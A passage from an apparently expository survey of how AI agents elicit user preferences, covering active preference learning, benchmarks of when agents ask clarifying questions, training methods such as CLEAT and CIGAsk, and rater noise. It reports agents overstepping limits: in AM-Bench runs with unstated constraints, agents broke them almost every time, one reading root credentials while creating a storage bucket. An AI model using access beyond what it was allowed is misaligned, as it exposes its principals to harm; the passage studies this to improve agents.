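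After five comparisons, MAPLE predicted the user's preferences on new routes with 85% to 88% accuracy, depending on the language model, while a method that used only comparisons reached 79%. MAPLE's advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew, so the instruction helps most when the agent can ask only a few questions. Language nearly determined which concepts mattered and in what proportion, while the comparisons mainly adjusted how strongly they mattered.

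Misreading the instruction can also do harm. In a second test with a simulated household robot, GPT-4o mini badly misread certain instructions. After five comparisons, the robot's behaviour was further from what the user wanted than if the system had ignored the instruction. Five answers may therefore not be enough to correct a confident mistake at the start. This pattern matters more than the accuracy figures, because all the users were simulated and the language models date from 2024.

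MAPLE also lets users skip questions they can't answer and say why. A language model uses those explanations to search the highest-ranked questions for one the user could answer. On the route task, simulated users could answer about 64% of all possible questions but only 43% of those the system ranked highest. This drop is expected, because the ranking measure scores a pair highest when every candidate goal makes either choice equally likely. Filtering with the language model raised the share to 58%, still below the rate for randomly chosen questions. Mahmud and colleagues note that other measures could replace theirs, and information gain would be the obvious one to try.

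### Asking about what the teacher neglected

People also teach robots by demonstration, but they attend to some things more than others. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a mug of coffee may keep it away from a laptop but not notice how close it passes to a person. A robot that treats every aspect of the demonstration as equally reliable may infer that the teacher doesn't mind hot coffee near people. It then uses its first comparisons to correct that mistake. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot infer what its teacher neglected and ask about that.

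The robot first sorts the features of the task into three groups. A test from the same team's earlier work uses variance in the demonstrations to separate features the person handled well from those she neglected. The robot also asks a language model ten times whether each feature matters and takes the majority answer. For example, distance from the laptop matters, but distance from an apple on the table does not.

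It then builds a starting belief about how much weight each feature deserves:

- For features the person taught well, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero.
- For neglected features, it discards the evidence from the demonstrations and starts with a flat belief, in which no weight is more plausible than another.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the pairs with the highest information gain are those that differ in these features. The robot therefore doesn't need a separate rule to ask about them.

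Before a set of comparisons, the agent can also tell the person what it is unsure how to handle, such as the distance to the laptop, and ask her to focus on that. It then interprets her answers assuming that she ignored everything else.

In simulation, Merker and colleagues tested 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, with a robot arm carrying either a sharp utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. They scored the robot's preferred movements by the true reward. The new starting belief beat standard active preference learning by 13.0% on average after five comparisons and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a scene where the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

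The explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, they helped for the first few comparisons, and then the robot's performance declined. It had learned a lot about that feature but nothing about how to balance it against the others. The team suggests drawing the person's attention to more features as the robot becomes more certain, but has not tested this.

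Twelve people then took part in a user study of the coffee task. Each tried all four combinations of starting belief (old or new) and explanation (with or without), answering ten comparisons on each of two tasks per combination. The new belief and the explanation each improved what the robot learned by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The new belief had no effect on workload, since people could not see the robot's beliefs.

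However, participants did not clearly prefer explanations. One wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without help. Their answers also gave no clear evidence that explanations helped them express what the robot needed to learn.

The effects were large for a study of twelve people, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants the four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and staying away from the person, so nobody had to discover or express their own preferences. A computer produced the flawed demonstrations, and the robot received the correct list of neglected features instead of working it out. The study shows that people answer better when they know what a question is about, but it did not test whether the robot could identify what a real person's demonstrations had neglected.

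Merker and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stand-in for a cat. When the demonstrations didn't account for the cat, the robot carried the knife noticeably closer to it after ten standard comparisons than it did with the new method.

The participants in the coffee study watched simulated movements because trying arbitrary ones on a real arm is dangerous. A safety filter would have removed the dangerous movements, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour, and reward models trained on such comparisons overrate behaviour that people would reject. An inbox agent can avoid this problem more easily because it can show its principal a plan to delete 2,000 messages without deleting any.

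### Comparisons or words?

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice between two options carries at most one bit. The best pair of inboxes offered only 0.37 bits. The agent could instead ask, "Do you want any old mail deleted?" With the same starting probabilities, her answer provides 0.88 bits if she never makes a mistake and 0.62 if she is wrong one time in twenty. The question does better because it is about the one thing that separates deletion from the other two goals, and she presumably knows the answer.

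An open question could reveal even more, including a goal the agent had not thought of. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 388 people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In their method, called generative active task elicitation, a language model interviews someone and then predicts that person's judgements on new cases. They had the model predict which articles people would like, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, and which email addresses they thought were valid. Each person spent up to five minutes being interviewed, labelling examples or writing a description of what they wanted.

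Open-ended questions led to better predictions of people's judgments about articles and email addresses than their own written descriptions did. The two methods did about equally well on judgments about stealing bread. For articles, open-ended questions also led to better predictions than having people label existing examples. People generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, and yes-or-no questions and labelling were especially easy. Many found that the interview raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

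The experiment used GPT-4 from 2023, and a current model would probably ask better questions. The experiment also did not include pairwise comparisons. People in the labelling groups judged one example at a time, so the results show that words can beat labels, but not how words would compare with well-chosen pairs.

Words have the clearest advantage when the right goal is missing from the agent's list. Information gain measures only how well a question separates the listed goals, so it leaves out the value of discovering another one. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games, which are models in which only the human knows the goal and the agent must infer it from what the human does. The extended version lets the set of goals change along the way, which suits the agent described earlier that writes its candidate goals in plain words.

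Human raters gave this agent's grocery baskets scores of 75% to 77%, depending on how it ranked its goals, compared with 65% for an agent that worked from the full conversation without a list. For household robot tasks, the scores were 62% to 63% compared with 44%. The list made the agent slower. A language model played all the users. The underlying reward also counts how many goals the agent has satisfied, so "don't buy dairy" has the same weight as a preferred flavour, although a shopper with an allergy would want the dairy rule treated as a limit.

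Words can be as ambiguous as any other instruction. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model commands such as "Stay away", without saying from what, along with a demonstration of a robot arm's movement. The model compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm had swung wide of a laptop, the command probably meant "Stay away from the laptop". The model's suggestions included the right reading 76.4% of the time.

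The larger system, Masked IRL, also uses clarified instructions to decide which parts of the scene the reward should ignore. With clear instructions, it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that used language less directly. An inbox agent could similarly use its principal's past behaviour to clarify an instruction. If she has archived every shop newsletter by hand for a year, "clean up" becomes much less ambiguous.

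But the model produced only 1.12 readings on average for each ambiguous command, so when it was wrong, it had usually produced a single mistaken reading. An error rate of about a quarter is acceptable for a robot learning in simulation, but an agent about to empty the trash should show the principal its reading before acting.

An agent can also combine comparisons and words by asking which option a person prefers and why. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people compare mushrooms, say which one was better on each feature, and describe in words which features mattered. Their method treats the features a person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, then creates extra training pairs by swapping those features between the mushrooms and keeping the same winner.

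In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, this method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. People who gave reasons did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared. As in the coffee study, the researchers gave participants the preferences to apply.

It is riskier with real mail to assume that the principal doesn't care about what she leaves unmentioned. If she says she chose X because the adverts were gone, she may still care about her starred messages, and may not have mentioned them because it never occurred to her that the agent might touch them.

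Comparisons work well when people can recognise what they want but can't describe it, such as a good backflip. They also work well for trade-offs, such as how much longer a drive may take for better scenery. Most people would struggle to give a number, but they can choose between two routes on a map. For goals nobody has listed, the agent should ask an open question first, then use comparisons to settle the details.

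Words are also better for ruling something out. A principal who never wants her old mail deleted could tell the agent "delete nothing" once. With comparisons, assuming her errors are independent, she would have to pick X over Y four times before the agent's odds that she wants the mail deleted rather than archived fell below one in a thousand.

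## Do agents ask when they should, and can preference training teach them to?

Whether an ordinary language-model agent asks a question depends on habits from its training and on the software around it, not on a calculation of the question's value. In 2026 several research groups measured those habits, and others tried to change them.

### Recovering the task a user has in mind

Most tests of agents mix two abilities, finding out what the user wants and doing it. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) tested only the first. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the user's task.

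The researchers took fully specified tasks that involved buying a particular product on Amazon, producing a professional document, or completing a job on the command line. They placed each real task among 14 similar ones. A language model then played a user who knew the real task but began vaguely and revealed more as the conversation went on. For example, a user who wanted a toy excavator might open with "I need something to keep him busy". After each turn, the assistant ranked the 15 candidates in a separate conversation, so the list could not influence what it said to the user. It succeeded if the real task ranked first when it decided to stop talking and start work.

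The 14 models averaged 22% on shopping, 28% on professional work and 32% on the command line, while guessing would succeed 7% of the time. The models were three sizes of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, five sizes of Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. Scores varied widely around these averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, recovered 61% of the command-line tasks but only 14% of the shopping tasks. With complete instructions, every model scored between 81% and 88% on shopping, so lack of skill does not explain the low scores there. The researchers set the models' reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off, which may have lowered the scores.

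Each model committed after a similar number of turns in all three domains. The GPT-5.4 models stopped after one or two turns, the Claude and Gemini models after about four to six, and Qwen3.5-9B after six to nine. Taking more turns helped little by itself, since Qwen3.5-9B recovered 16% of the shopping tasks and GPT-5.4 recovered 13%.

Fifty people who played the assistant did better, finding the right product 48% of the time, but their simulated users opened with easier, more concrete requests, so this figure is not comparable with the 22% to 32% above. Each person was assigned one of five products. On the same products, the best model, GLM-5.1, scored 37% and the median model about 25%, though with so few sessions the gap between people and GLM-5.1 could be chance. Results also varied greatly by product. Most models found the right dog treats nearly every time, while almost none ever found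 the right travel mug.

In a follow-up test, the models guessed the product after reading the human participants' conversations, and their median score rose from 25% to 49.5%. They could draw the right conclusion when someone else had asked good questions, but had not asked such questions themselves.

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping tasks in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward for ranking the real task highly, minus a small penalty for each turn. Correct recovery rose from 15% to 20% with supervised fine-tuning and to 24% with reinforcement learning. Confidence changed more, with the share of conversations that ended with the model confident and wrong falling from 53% to 31% and 19%, respectively. In most of the remaining failures, the model was wrong but unsure.

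That change is useful because an agent that detects its own uncertainty can show its plan before acting. But the trained models' uncertainty also fell less over a conversation than the original model's, so training seems to have lowered their confidence more than it improved their questioning. On the five products from the human study, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 27.5%, about the same as the 26.6% it scored before training.

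All these figures depend on a simulated user. Replacing it with real people barely changed the rate of correct recovery, which was 41% with people and 42% with the simulation. But those people were describing tasks they had already completed, so the comparison is weak evidence about users who don't yet know what they want.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

AM-Bench, the set of tasks with a vague or missing goal, context or constraints, shows which gaps prompt an agent to ask. Huang and colleagues ran 48 tasks with five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. These models are newer than those in the shopping study, though developers have since released stronger ones. Each model ran in four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and carries out its tool calls). With complete instructions, the agents finished the job without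 breaking a constraint in 76.5% of runs. The table gives the results for incomplete instructions.

| What was unclear | Asked a question | Finished the job | Broke no constraint | Finished and broke none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
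| Constraints, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. Some of the failures on instructions with missing goals were therefore sensible behaviour. But when an instruction had no goal, the agents asked for one in fewer than a third of runs.

The agents asked least when the instructions left out the constraints. In those runs they finished about as often as with complete instructions, but 95% of the time they broke an unstated constraint. For example, GLM-5.3, running in the Codex harness, completed a task to create a storage bucket in all six runs. It left an account profile and a set of root credentials alone when the instructions stated the constraints, but read both in every run where the constraints were missing.

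The zero in the last row is partly due to a harsh scoring choice, which marks an agent down for breaking a rule it never saw. But principals do leave such rules unstated, and an agent creating a storage bucket could have asked whether it was allowed to open root credentials. It probably didn't ask because a missing constraint, unlike a missing goal, doesn't stop the work, so an agent that asks only when it is stuck won't ask about its limits.

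Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing the result of each run in which a system asked a question with that system's average result under complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2% on tasks with missing constraints, because the systems had asked questions in so few of those runs.

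The harness had a large effect on how often models asked. On average across the incomplete instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3% in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. A low rate of asking can therefore reflect the harness as well as the model's training, so a developer may be able to raise it without retraining.

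### When in a task a question helps

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much the value of an answer falls as the work proceeds. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions, stopped the agents from asking questions, and supplied the missing piece after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally takes. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts passed.

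The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require several tools. Agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time. Those that learned it a tenth of the way through succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as agents that had it from the start. Agents that learned it 30% of the way through succeeded 50% of the time, and by the 70% mark learning it no longer helped. Information about a missing input, such as which data source to use, became less useful more slowly, perhaps because agents can find some inputs by exploring. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when they got this information early, 36% when they got it at the midpoint, and 33% when they never got it.

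According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the full results are more mixed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through a task succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. The pattern was similar for missing constraints, with success rates of 81% when agents learned them early, 68% when they learned them late and 56% when they never did. On TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office tasks, timing made little difference. The groups were small. The MCP-Atlas figures for goals, for example, come from 18 pairings of a task and a model.

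These scores measure only whether the final result passed. In an inbox, the answer to "Do you want anything deleted?" stops being useful as soon as the agent empties the trash.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask freely in 100 office-task sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time. That is probably right for goals, but the "best time" comes mostly from the other two task sets, and the timing of goal information hardly mattered in the office tasks. Models that asked more did not succeed more often. Claude completed 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completed 3%.

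### How ordinary comparisons can teach guessing

This reluctance may come partly from how developers collect comparisons. Usually, a rater reads a conversation and chooses between two possible next replies. Suppose the user has written "Clean up my inbox". In one reply, the agent reports that it has archived 400 promotions and that 60 messages remain. In the other, it asks whether to archive, delete or sort. The first reply looks like finished work, so the question seems like a delay by comparison. A rater who also took "clean up" to mean archiving may not notice that the request was ambiguous.

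If seven in ten raters chose the report over the question, a reward model would learn to score the report about 0.85 points higher. Training the policy on that score would then make it guess more often, including on tasks that don't involve inboxes. The raters would have judged correctly from what they could see, but they would not have seen that the user wanted the mail sorted and had to move 400 messages back.

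In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed this explanation for why language models answer ambiguous requests by assuming one meaning. They call it speculation and test it only indirectly. They used a reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary next-reply preferences to pick the better of several clarifying questions, then trained three language models on its choices. This clearly helped one model and made little difference to the other two, so next-reply preferences were a poor guide to which question is useful. The experiment did not measure whether raters prefer a guess to a good question.

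### Judging the result instead of the reply

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is to delay the judgement until the conversation has produced a result:

1. The model writes several possible replies to a request, some of them questions and one a direct answer.
2. Several people who read the request in different ways each answer every question according to their own reading.
3. The model uses each person's reply to produce a final answer for that person.
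4. Each reply's score is the share of people who end up with the answer they wanted.
5. The higher-scoring reply in each pair becomes the preferred one. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose ten people ask an agent to clean up their inboxes. Five want promotions archived, three want old mail deleted and two want their mail sorted. If the agent archives without asking, it satisfies five. If it asks "Should I archive, delete or sort?" and acts correctly on each reply, it satisfies all ten. Asking "Do you want anything deleted?" satisfies eight, because the agent deletes for the three who say yes and archives for the other seven, two of whom wanted sorting. Asking "Which mail app do you use?" doesn't reveal what anyone wants, so the agent still archives for everyone and satisfies five. That ties with archiving without asking, and training breaks ties in favor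 of not asking, so the agent learns to avoid such questions.

The result is an ordinary set of comparisons, except for what the person has seen before judging, and the researchers trained on it with direct preference optimisation. The score also depends on the agent's skill, since a question gets no credit if the agent can't use the reply.

The researchers simulated the people in the experiment and used short factual questions that real users had typed into Google. Human annotators had recorded the answers that different readings of each question would call for. Of the 1,960 test questions, 1,172 were ambiguous. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, each with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a system gives wrong answers or misses expected ones.

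Among systems that always asked a question first, those trained on outcomes scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 on the three models. Those trained with the next-reply reward model scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5, so training on outcomes added roughly 4 to 6 points. Systems that never asked scored between 21 and 25.

Some of the benefit of asking may come from the simulated user. Asking helped even on unambiguous questions, which the researchers take as a sign that questions help a model recover answers in general. But GPT-4 played the user and knew the expected answer when it replied. The researchers discarded replies that contained that answer, but a reply can hint strongly at the answer without containing it. Such hints would affect both training methods, so they cast more doubt on the value of asking than on the gap between the methods.

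A more practical system chose whether to ask. After training on outcomes, it asked about 56% to 61% of the time and scored only about 3 to 4 points above never asking. The paper reports that it was 3% more accurate than earlier methods at judging when a question was necessary. This gain did not come from recognising ambiguity as people do. With Llama 2, its decisions matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random at the same rate. A classifier trained separately for the decision reached 59.0%, but its decisions led to slightly worse answers.

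Extending the method to agents would take a lot of work. A factual answer is quick to produce and check, but to judge a question about an inbox by its outcome, the agent would have to tidy a separate copy of the mailbox for each interpretation of the request, and a person would have to inspect the results. The experiment also allowed only one question per conversation, so it could not teach a model to follow up on an unclear reply.

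### Training without human comparisons

Three methods from 2026 also teach models to ask, but they take their rewards from elsewhere.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a question by how much it improves the result. The system runs the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the others it does whatever it would have done anyway, which may include asking something. The question's value is the difference between the average task scores of the two sets of runs. A small added model, the controller, learns to predict these values, and the agent itself learns from the scores of the individual runs.

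This value differs from information gain. If the only two flights left are with the same airline and arrive at different times, asking which airline the traveller prefers may reveal a lot about her without helping the agent choose. Asking when she has to arrive lets the agent choose between them. When the researchers used an estimate of information gain to choose which questions to try during training, the agent did worse in all six settings they checked. On airline and telecom customer service, it did worse than with no guidance.

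CLEAT had the highest average score in ten settings with Qwen3-4B, a small model. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method, and it correctly judged whether an instruction was complete 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5%. Its lead was slight elsewhere, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecom customer service. The value of asking a question also changes as the agent gets better at using replies and at guessing. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

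Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward how well a model asks and whether it should have asked at all. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by the effect of the user's reply on a frozen copy of the model:

reward for the question ∝ log P(right answer, with the reply) − log P(right answer, without it)

A second reward depends on whether the request was labeled ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or if it asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra. A third reward is for the accuracy of the final answer.

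On questions about financial tables, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Before reinforcement learning, it had never asked. Without the reward tied to the label, it asked on only 17% of the ambiguous requests. Without the reward for useful replies, it still asked on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. When the model under training scored its own questions in place of the frozen copy, it asked on only 23% of the ambiguous requests, and its answers got much worse. Each result comes from a single training run.

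A 26% error rate on clear requests is more annoying than it sounds, because only about 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

People who report software bugs often can't answer an agent's questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from real bug reports and found that an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error messages seemed to lower success the most, though the ranking is uncertain. They then trained CLARITI, an eight-billion-parameter model that only writes questions and passes the replies to a separate coding agent. Another language model judged whether its questions were varied, answerable by the user, about information that tends to affect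 success, and not already answered in the report.

The coding agent solved 36.8% of 250 tasks with CLARITI's questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's, 22.4% with no questions, and 41.6% with the complete report. CLARITI and GPT-5 were about equally good, since only three tasks separated them, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. When CLARITI was trained without the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than with no questions. Even with that reward, the complete report contained an answer to only 37% of CLARITI's questions.

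| Method | What training rewards | Does it use comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based preferences, Zhang and colleagues | Replies that lead more users to the answer they wanted | Yes, from simulated users |
| Task recovery, Dai and colleagues | Ranking the real task highly in few turns | No |
| CLEAT, Huang and colleagues | Task scores, with and without a question | No, it subtracts one score from another |
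| CIGAsk, Li and colleagues | Accurate answers, useful replies, and asking when a label calls for it | No |
| CLARITI, Vijayvargiya and colleagues | A language model's verdict on four qualities of the questions | No |

Nobody has run all five on the same tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank them. The closest thing to a direct test is the CLEAT experiments, which compared CLEAT with ACT, an earlier method that trains on preference pairs built from simulated conversations. CLEAT scored higher on all six reported measures. This is some evidence against using preference pairs when a task score is available, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

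The methods that don't use comparisons all rely on something that serves as an answer key: the real product, a task score, the right figure in a table or the complete bug report. The inbox task has no answer key, so judging outcomes by comparison is still worth the effort for tasks like it.

Most of these rewards give an agent no reason to ask for permission. Suppose all ten people in the earlier example want their promotions archived, but would like the agent to check with them first. The reward counts all ten as satisfied whether or not the agent asks before archiving, so the tie-break teaches it to archive without asking. CLEAT would value the question at zero, or less if the task penalizes each turn. CIGAsk's label is the easiest of these rewards to adapt, because it rewards asking whenever an annotator has decided that the agent should. The annotators would have to mark requests that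 need the principal's approval as well as ambiguous ones.

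## What happens when the judgements are noisy or people disagree?

An unexpected label may be a mistake, where the rater meant to choose the other option. It may also accurately record a preference that another rater doesn't share, or that the same rater will change by next week. Developers often call all of these labels "noise", as if they were all mistakes, but a method that corrects mistakes can make it harder to handle disagreement and changing preferences.

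### Four problems that look alike in the data

In the inbox example, 880 of 1,000 contractors preferred the run that archived promotions over the one that deleted old mail. The other 120 could have chosen deletion for at least four reasons.

Some raters may have clicked the wrong button or not looked properly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored an AI reply that merely repeated the prompt 47 out of 100 once and 1 another time. People are also bad at noticing such errors afterwards. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice in 91% of these 200 trials. The page didn't show the other answer for comparison, so this doesn't mean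 that their original choices were careless. But an agent that shows its principal a recorded choice and waits for an objection will probably miss most recording errors.

Other raters may have read the task differently. If the contractors had to pick "the cleaner inbox", some would take that to mean emptier and others better organised. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which can mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will answer consistently, so asking the same question twice won't reveal the misunderstanding. Developers have to ask raters how they understood the instruction, or tell them what to focus on, as the robot in the coffee study did.

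A third group may really want old mail gone. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of comparisons in which several people judged each pair. Raters preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read a sample of the disputes and assigned one or more causes to each. The most common cause was disagreement about how long an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the sampled disputes in the first collection and 44% in the second. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24%. The researchers inferred these causes without interviewing the raters.

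About a fifth of the disputes came from ambiguous requests, where each answer suited a different valid reading. The best reply to such a request may be a clarifying question, but it can score poorly. In a separate set of real user requests, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found six ambiguous ones where a model had asked for clarification. An AI judge marked that reply as the loser in five of them.

Finally, preferences change. Someone who wants old mail deleted in December may want it back in April, when her taxes are due. People also form preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. In data that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, one rater scored the same neutral answer about a celebrity 87 once and 54 another time. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harm and a reworded version 0.

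### How often people agree

People mostly agree about whether an agent has finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 89% to 99% of runs by computer-using agents, depending on the agent. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the figure for agents that operate phones was 88%. Using written safety criteria for each case, two reviewers for *LPS-Bench* (2026) agreed on 210 of 216 runs.

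Agreement is lower when the question is which of two answers is better:

- For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 58% of pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.
- In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared replies in emotional conversations. Two raters agreed 58% of the time on average, when guessing would give about 50%.
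- In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four possible verdicts on each pair and all agreed on 39% of pairs, compared with 6% for guessing.
- In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five raters compared 120 pairs of answers and reached 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. The researchers had already dropped a sixth rater for agreeing less with the rest.

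These tasks differ in many ways, so no single factor explains the gap between the two kinds of judgement. But raters will probably agree more easily on whether an agent deleted a starred message than on which of two inboxes looks tidier.

The study of research reports treats the experts' 71% agreement rate as a practical ceiling on how well any model could predict their choices. That is correct if experts split evenly on some pairs and never disagree on the rest. If they are equally likely to err on every pair, a perfect model would match a single expert about 83% of the time. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

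People also don't always agree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the disagreement between people comes from inconsistency within each person. Using AI raters doesn't resolve these disagreements, since *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings matched human ratings much less closely on answers that people disagreed about.

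### Updating on a label that may be wrong

If a person has a fixed preference but records the wrong one 20% of the time, independently each time, two of her answers will agree 68% of the time. This matches the result above, so a 20% error rate is plausible for an everyday judgement, but the match doesn't show that errors caused that result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real labelling noise between 5% and 20%.

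An agent can allow for such errors when it updates its beliefs. Let ε be the chance that the recorded label is the reverse of the choice the Bradley–Terry model describes. Then

P(record shows X) = (1 − ε) × P(she chooses X) + ε × (1 − P(she chooses X))

In the inbox example, the principal appeared to choose X, with the promotions archived, over Y, with the old mail deleted. With ε at 0.2, the calculation becomes:

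| Goal | Before | Chance that the record shows X | After, with 20% flips | After, with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive promotions | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Delete old mail | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Sort only | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The probability of deletion is more than twice what it was without flips. The agent now needs seven answers in favour of X, instead of four, to bring the odds of deletion against archiving below one in a thousand. A single answer can change the odds between two goals by at most a factor of 4, however strongly the principal prefers archiving.

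An agent that expects errors also has less reason to ask. The information gain from comparing X and Y falls from 0.37 bits to 0.12, and the gain from comparing either of the other two pairs of inboxes is even smaller. If the agent asked only when it expected to gain more than 0.2 bits, as in the earlier example, it would now ask none of these questions. That would be a poor response to noise if the agent then emptied somebody's trash on a guess. It would be better to ask a plain question in words, which the principal is less likely to get wrong.

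### What more labels can and cannot fix

When raters make mistakes independently, the right remedy is to collect more labels for each comparison. If each rater picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority vote of five raters is wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Adding raters doesn't correct errors that raters share. If seven in ten raters prefer a confident wrong guess to a clarifying question, as in the earlier example, asking a thousand more people would only give a more precise estimate of that 70%.

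Errors can also be biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters whose harm ratings were inconsistent also rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters aren't necessarily right, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. But the result is evidence against treating inconsistency as random error that averages out.

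A wrong model of the rater causes errors that more data can't remove. Suppose the true reward gap between two options is 4, so people prefer the better one 98% of the time, but 20% of labels are flipped. The better option then wins only 79% of the recorded comparisons, and a reward model that assumes no flips will estimate a gap of 1.3. A true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.6. Because flips compress strong preferences more than weak ones, an agent could mistake a user's strong objection to losing tax records for a mild preference, like one for tidy folders.

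Wrong labels shrink the gaps between the options' scores but preserve their ranking, which makes the damage hard to see. Wu trained two reward models with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it for the larger one. Yet reversing 10% lowered accuracy on new pairs, the figure developers usually check, by less than one percentage point.

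### How pooling hides what people stand to lose

Suppose a developer is considering automatic deletion of old mail. Sixty per cent of users would gain 1 unit of benefit from it, and 40% would lose 10. If everyone reports their preference perfectly, deletion beats leaving the mail alone by 60 to 40, and a reward model scores it about 0.4 points higher. The average effect is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

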